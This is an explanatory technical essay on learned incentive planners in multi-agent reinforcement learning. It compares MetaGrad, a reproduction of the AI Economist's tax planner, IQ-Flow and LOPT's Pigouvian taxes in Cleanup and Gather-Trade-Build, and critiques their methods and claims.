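The planner in the AI Economist learns by trial and error, setting taxes and repeating what improves welfare, without knowing how the agents learn. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced MetaGrad, which gives the planner this knowledge. MetaGrad is a centralised version of LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward each other. They tested MetaGrad and a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in both Cleanup and Gather-Trade-Build, so their results also show which game is harder for a planner.

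### Looking ahead through the agents' learning

The planner is a neural network with weights $\eta$. It turns the state of the game and the agents' actions into incentives, which are payments in Cleanup and tax rates in Gather-Trade-Build. Its problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t^{\text{planner}}\right] - \psi \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat\theta^i = \arg\max_{\theta^i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\eta,t}^{i}\right] \text{ for each agent } i$$

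$R^{\text{planner}}$ measures welfare, $\psi$ is the planner's cost of providing the incentives, and $R_\eta^i$ is agent $i$'s reward, including incentives. The planner's objective is to find the incentives that lead to the highest welfare once every agent has learned its best response to them.

Taken literally, this would mean training the agents to the end for every set of incentives the planner considers. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) stays close to that idea. It penalises any shortfall from the agent's best possible return, and has to find a nearly optimal policy for the agent again at each step. MetaGrad looks only one learning update ahead:

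1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy once, using its reward with the incentives included.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. The planner changes its incentives in the direction that would have raised welfare in this new episode.

The new episode then serves as step 1 of the next round, so the look-ahead needs no extra play. For step 4, the planner uses the same kind of gradient as LIO, with welfare in place of one agent's reward:

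$$\nabla_\eta J = \sum_i \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^i} J \;-\; \nabla_\eta \psi$$

The two factors in the sum are again the agent's response to the incentives and the benefit of that response, here to the group's welfare.

The planner needs the agents' weights and learning updates to calculate the response. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing these with models that imitate the agents' behaviour. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) avoids the requirement in theory by using a planner that only observes behaviour and changes its incentives more slowly than the agents adapt. But the planner must know a region of suitable incentives in advance to converge from any starting point in that region.

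### Paying for a clean river

The difference between the two kinds of planner is clearest in Escape Room, the small lever-pulling game described earlier. With five agents and two levers, the best possible result is about 26 points, which is 30 for the three agents that leave, minus 2 for the levers and just over 2 for the payments. MetaGrad reached this, and also reached the best result of about 40 with ten agents and five levers. The ordinary planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's training settings.

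For Cleanup, Yang and colleagues used two agents on the 7 by 7 map from the LIO experiments, where agents can't turn. The planner sets separate incentives for firing the cleaning beam, collecting an apple and doing anything else, and can adjust them to the situation. It also sees which agents have just used the beam.

Over ten runs, MetaGrad reached a high collective return by paying one agent to clean while the other picked apples. With the ordinary planner, the agents occasionally cleaned, but then both went after any apples that grew, and the return stayed low. The task was easier for both planners because the researchers had already singled out cleaning as something to pay for.

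*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) introduced a later planner that doesn't need access to the agents' weights. The planner stores the agents' past experience and uses it to estimate which action is best for the group and which is best for the agent under the current incentives, then adjusts the incentives until the two actions match. Guresti and colleagues report that it beat MetaGrad in Escape Room and two-player Cleanup. They left Gather-Trade-Build for later work because a tax changes rewards less directly than a payment does.

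### Taxes in a smaller economy

In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner's goal was equality multiplied by productivity. The map was 15 by 15 squares, and each 100-step episode was divided into ten tax years. Each method had four runs. Yang and colleagues first trained the agents and the planner together from the start, without the gradual introduction of taxes that the AI Economist relies on. MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both the ordinary planner and the US federal rates.

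It did so through higher productivity. Equality was lower than under the US rates, although it is described as similar in the caption to the results. The two most skilled agents paid much less tax than under the US rates, and they built and traded more. As a result, the less skilled agents sold more materials and had higher incomes both before and after redistribution, but they fell further behind the richest agents.

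MetaGrad set much higher rates than the US schedule on the first 10 coins of income and lower rates on income from 10 to 39. The high rates on the first 10 coins matter mainly for agents that sell only one or two units of material in a year. Suppose the rate on the first 9.7 coins is 80%. A house pays at least 10 coins, so every agent that builds one during the year pays 7.8 coins in tax on that first part of its income. This tax doesn't reduce what the agent gains from a second house. If every agent earns more than 9.7 coins, equal redistribution gives each of them exactly those 7.8 coins back.

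The tax rates in the top three brackets, which start at 160.7 coins, probably mean little. A tax year has only ten steps, and building another house takes at least two, one to move and one to build. Even the most skilled builder can finish at most five houses in a year and earn 150 coins from them, if the payments are the same as in the original game. Yang and colleagues note that the highest bracket got the lowest rate in one run, but perhaps no agent ever paid that rate.

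### The AI Economist falls short

In a second set of runs, all the methods started with agents that had already learned to play without taxes. For the ordinary planner, the cap on tax rates also rose gradually from 10% to 100%. Yang and colleagues meant this planner as a version of the AI Economist, rebuilt from the description in the 2020 preprint. In that preprint, Zheng and colleagues had reported that the AI Economist clearly outperformed the US tax rates.

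The rebuilt planner didn't beat the US rates. It ended up taxing the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled agent stopped gathering. MetaGrad beat the rebuilt planner, and in three of the four runs it also beat the US rates. In the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes.

One MetaGrad run shows how a planner can go wrong even when it accounts for the agents' learning. After 1,300 episodes, high taxes on the skilled agents had made incomes almost equal, and welfare peaked. The agents then learned that building was no longer worthwhile, and activity was lowest near episode 8,900. By episode 100,000, the planner had adopted a tax schedule similar to the US one, but with lower rates on income from 39 to 84 coins, and production had recovered.

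A look-ahead of one update is too short to prevent this, because agents cut back their work over many updates. The printed gradient is also incomplete for a tax, because it includes only the effects of incentives on what agents learn and omits the immediate transfer of coins from rich to poor. It is enough in Cleanup, where payments don't change the apples or the waste.

An ordinary planner has the opposite weakness. Its reward reflects the gain in equality at once, but much of the lost production comes later, as the agents learn. This would push it towards setting taxes too high, which fits the rates it chose.

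### Does the smaller setting explain the failure?

The two versions of the AI Economist differ in map size and in much else. The left column gives the settings Zheng and colleagues published in 2021.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 25 × 25 or 40 × 40 | 15 × 15 |
| Episode | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |
| Tax year | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| Training with taxes | 1 billion steps | 20 million steps |
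| Time for the tax cap to reach 100% | 27 million steps | 0.8 million steps |
| Runs per setting | 5 or 10 | 4 |

MetaGrad found taxes in the small economy that beat the US rates, so the economy's size can't fully explain why the ordinary planner failed to find such taxes.

The short training is a more likely cause. In the original, the bonus that keeps the planner's early choices varied shrinks over 50 million steps, while the whole taxed phase in the smaller version lasted only 20 million. The gap is narrower in tax years, with 2 million in the smaller version and 10 million in the original, but the agents still had far less time to learn how to respond to different taxes.

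The rebuilt planner also seems to lack this gradual reduction, since Yang and colleagues list a single fixed weight for the bonus. They worked from the earlier preprint, so the planner they tested differs from the final AI Economist.

Their search for good training settings may have added to the problem. They trained 128 random combinations for 500 episodes each, dropped the worse half, and repeated this until one was left. By then the winner had trained for 3,500 episodes, under 2% of the full length. If the search used the same rising cap, no tax rate could have exceeded about 50% by that point. All the methods went through the same kind of search, so none had an unfair advantage, but it favours settings that do well early, and in MetaGrad's run early success did not reliably predict later results.

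The ten-step tax year is harder to judge. Very short tax years also held back Karten and colleagues' planner, but their language-model workers have to adapt within the year, while reinforcement learners can adapt over thousands of episodes. The planner's goal also differed slightly from the original. The smaller version adds up welfare at every step of the episode, so a coin earned on step 10 counts 91 times and one earned on step 90 counts 11. In the original, only final welfare matters, apart from discounting.

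The US rates are also hard to beat on this measure of welfare. Even in the full-sized experiments, there was one map of the six on which the learned tax did not do significantly better. The smaller version's failure is good evidence that the AI Economist is hard to reproduce and depends on its training schedule, but weak evidence against the original results.

### Why Cleanup is harder for an ordinary planner

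The gap between MetaGrad and the ordinary planner was much larger in Cleanup and Escape Room than in Gather-Trade-Build. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the planner gets. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever, so a payment of 0.5 or 0.7 still leaves it worse off than doing nothing. A planner that tries both gets no improvement from either, so its feedback doesn't push it toward trying 1.1. Cleaning has a similar but less exact threshold, because the payment has to make up for the apples the cleaner misses.

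In Gather-Trade-Build, agents earn coins whatever the tax rate. If the rate rises from 30% to 40%, equality and production both change a little, and the planner can learn from the change. Yang and colleagues say that Gather-Trade-Build isn't known to be a sequential social dilemma. Its agents are productive without a planner, so a planner that sets taxes badly still has a working economy to learn from.

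MetaGrad can learn even when payments are below the threshold. Its gradient measures how a slightly higher payment would change the agent's next update, and this isn't zero at a payment of 0.5. The higher payment makes the agent's policy move away from the lever a little more slowly, and the gradient also reflects that more lever-pulling would raise welfare.

This explanation is convincing for Escape Room but a little too strong for Cleanup. Yang and colleagues write that an ordinary planner gets no feedback if payments are too low. But in their own runs with that planner, the agents sometimes cleaned and then picked the apples that grew, so the planner's feedback in Cleanup must have been weak and late, but not absent.

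The agents' observations probably matter as well. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents see the current tax rates, so an agent that has experienced many schedules can respond to a new one in the same episode. The AI Economist's long training prepares agents to do this. Agents in Cleanup see only the map, so they can't respond to a new payment until they have received it and learned from it, and by then the planner's episode is over. Showing Cleanup agents the current payment rates would test how much of the difficulty comes from not seeing them.

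### Charging agents for their effect on others

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm their actions do to others. The usual example is a carbon tax. Economists call side effects on others externalities. When the externality is a benefit, the tax becomes a subsidy equal to that benefit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clearing one square of waste in Cleanup leads to 10 extra apples, which five agents share equally, and that the cleaner misses 4 apples while it works. The cleaner gets 2 of the extra apples but misses 4, so it loses 2 points and has no incentive to clean, even though the group gains 6. The Pigouvian subsidy is 8 points, the value of the extra apples that go to the other four agents. With the subsidy, the cleaner gains 6 points, which equals the group's gain.

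If the orchard already has more apples than the agents can pick, clearing another square helps nobody, so the subsidy should be zero. A Pigouvian scheme therefore doesn't pay for useless cleaning, whereas a contract with a fixed price per square does. The income tax in Gather-Trade-Build has a different purpose, because building a house does the other agents little harm and buying the materials even helps them. The tax is meant to redistribute income, and the lost production is a side effect.

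Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applied the Pigouvian idea to sequential social dilemmas. The name stands for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax. They define the externality of agent $i$'s action $a_i$ as

$$E^i = Q^*(s, a^*) - Q(s, a^*_{-i}, a_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the group's expected total reward, $a^*$ is the best joint action, and $a^*_{-i}$ is the other agents' part of it. $E^i$ is how much expected reward the group loses when agent $i$ departs from $a^*$ and the others follow it.

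This isn't quite a Pigouvian tax, because the group's loss includes agent $i$'s own gain. If an action gives the agent 4 points and takes 6 from the others, the group loses 2, so the tax would be 2 and the agent would still gain 2. A Pigouvian tax would be 6. The defined tax is also never negative, so it can't act as a subsidy. The printed formula adds the tax to the agent's reward when it should subtract it.

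These mistakes matter less because the method never calculates $E^i$. Nobody knows the best joint action in Cleanup, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the ideal charge has to be approximated.

### How the planner collects and pays

LOPT uses a central planner that sees the whole map, the agents' actions and their rewards. On every step, it chooses a tax rate $\tau_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent. Agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ then changes by

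$$F_i = -\tau_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \tau_j r_j$$

The first term is a share of what the agent has just earned, and the second is its share of the tax collected from all the agents. If four harvesters each pick one apple and pay 20%, they keep 0.8 points each. The planner can give all 0.8 points of revenue to the cleaner, which then earns as much as each harvester.

The planner can also save revenue in a "bank" and pay it out later, which is useful in Cleanup because agents often clean when there are no apples to tax. Paying agents when they clean also helps with credit assignment. Training penalizes the planner if taxes and allowances don't balance, so the cleaner's pay comes mostly from the harvesters. LIO, by contrast, created almost all of the reward that its agents gave each other.

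The planner learns its rates by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the group's total reward as its objective. Hua and colleagues argue that rates which maximise this total must approximate the Pigouvian tax, because if an agent still preferred a harmful action after tax, other rates would give a higher total. The proof does not account for the agents' influence on one another, which is a large omission in a game where the value of cleaning depends on who else is cleaning.

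Even if the argument holds, it shows only that the planner's rates make agents choose the right actions. In the example above, any subsidy over 2 points makes cleaning worthwhile. Subsidies of 3 and 8 would get the same square cleaned and produce the same apples, so the planner cannot learn from the results which one matches the external benefit. The claim that LOPT "explicitly" quantifies externalities is therefore too strong, because its rates show which agents the planner encourages but not how much good or harm each agent does.

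### LOPT in Cleanup

Hua and colleagues tested LOPT in four versions of Cleanup and report the results as learning curves. MOA and SCM in the table are earlier methods that give agents intrinsic rewards. MOA is based on modelling how agents affect each other, and SCM on curiosity and empowerment.

| Version | Baselines | LOPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 7 × 7, can turn | Most came close to the best result, LIO did not | Close to the best |
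| Two agents, 10 × 10, can turn | Self-interested agents, MOA and SCM did much better than inequity-averse agents; LIO failed | Close to the best |
| Two agents, 10 × 10, always face upwards | LIO was unstable | Stable |
| Five agents, 18 × 25 | Self-interested agents, MOA and SCM | Ahead of all three |

The result on the smallest map is weak evidence for LOPT, because even self-interested agents nearly solved that version. They probably did so because they could turn. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that always faces upwards can't stay among the apples and fire at the river, so it risks losing apples to its partner whenever it cleans. An agent that can turn may be able to do both from almost the same place, which would remove much of the dilemma.

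The five-agent version is a better test. Its episodes last 1,000 steps, and apple growth has the same maximum rate and waste threshold as in DeepMind's later code. In one episode, three agents cleaned at the start. One of them became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances. The other two split their time between the river and the orchard, receiving allowances for cleaning and paying tax on their apples. The last two agents only picked apples and paid heavy taxes.

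Hua and colleagues chose the baselines for this version by how well they had performed on the larger two-agent map. This excluded inequity-averse agents, even though Hughes and colleagues had designed them for five-player Cleanup and found that they did well there. The taxed agents beat self-interested agents, which shows that the taxes help, but not that they help more than inequity aversion does.

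LOPT's success also makes MetaGrad's advantage harder to explain, because LOPT's planner learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, as did the planner that failed in Cleanup for Yang and colleagues. LOPT may have succeeded partly because its agents could turn in three of the four versions, so they produced some apples, and hence some feedback, without the planner's help. That can't explain its success in the fourth version, where agents always face upwards. LOPT's planner also has a memory of earlier steps and a bank, and either could make learning easier. Hua and colleagues didn't include MetaGrad among their baselines, so it's unclear whether a planner in Cleanup needs to account for how the agents learn or just needs a better way to pay them.
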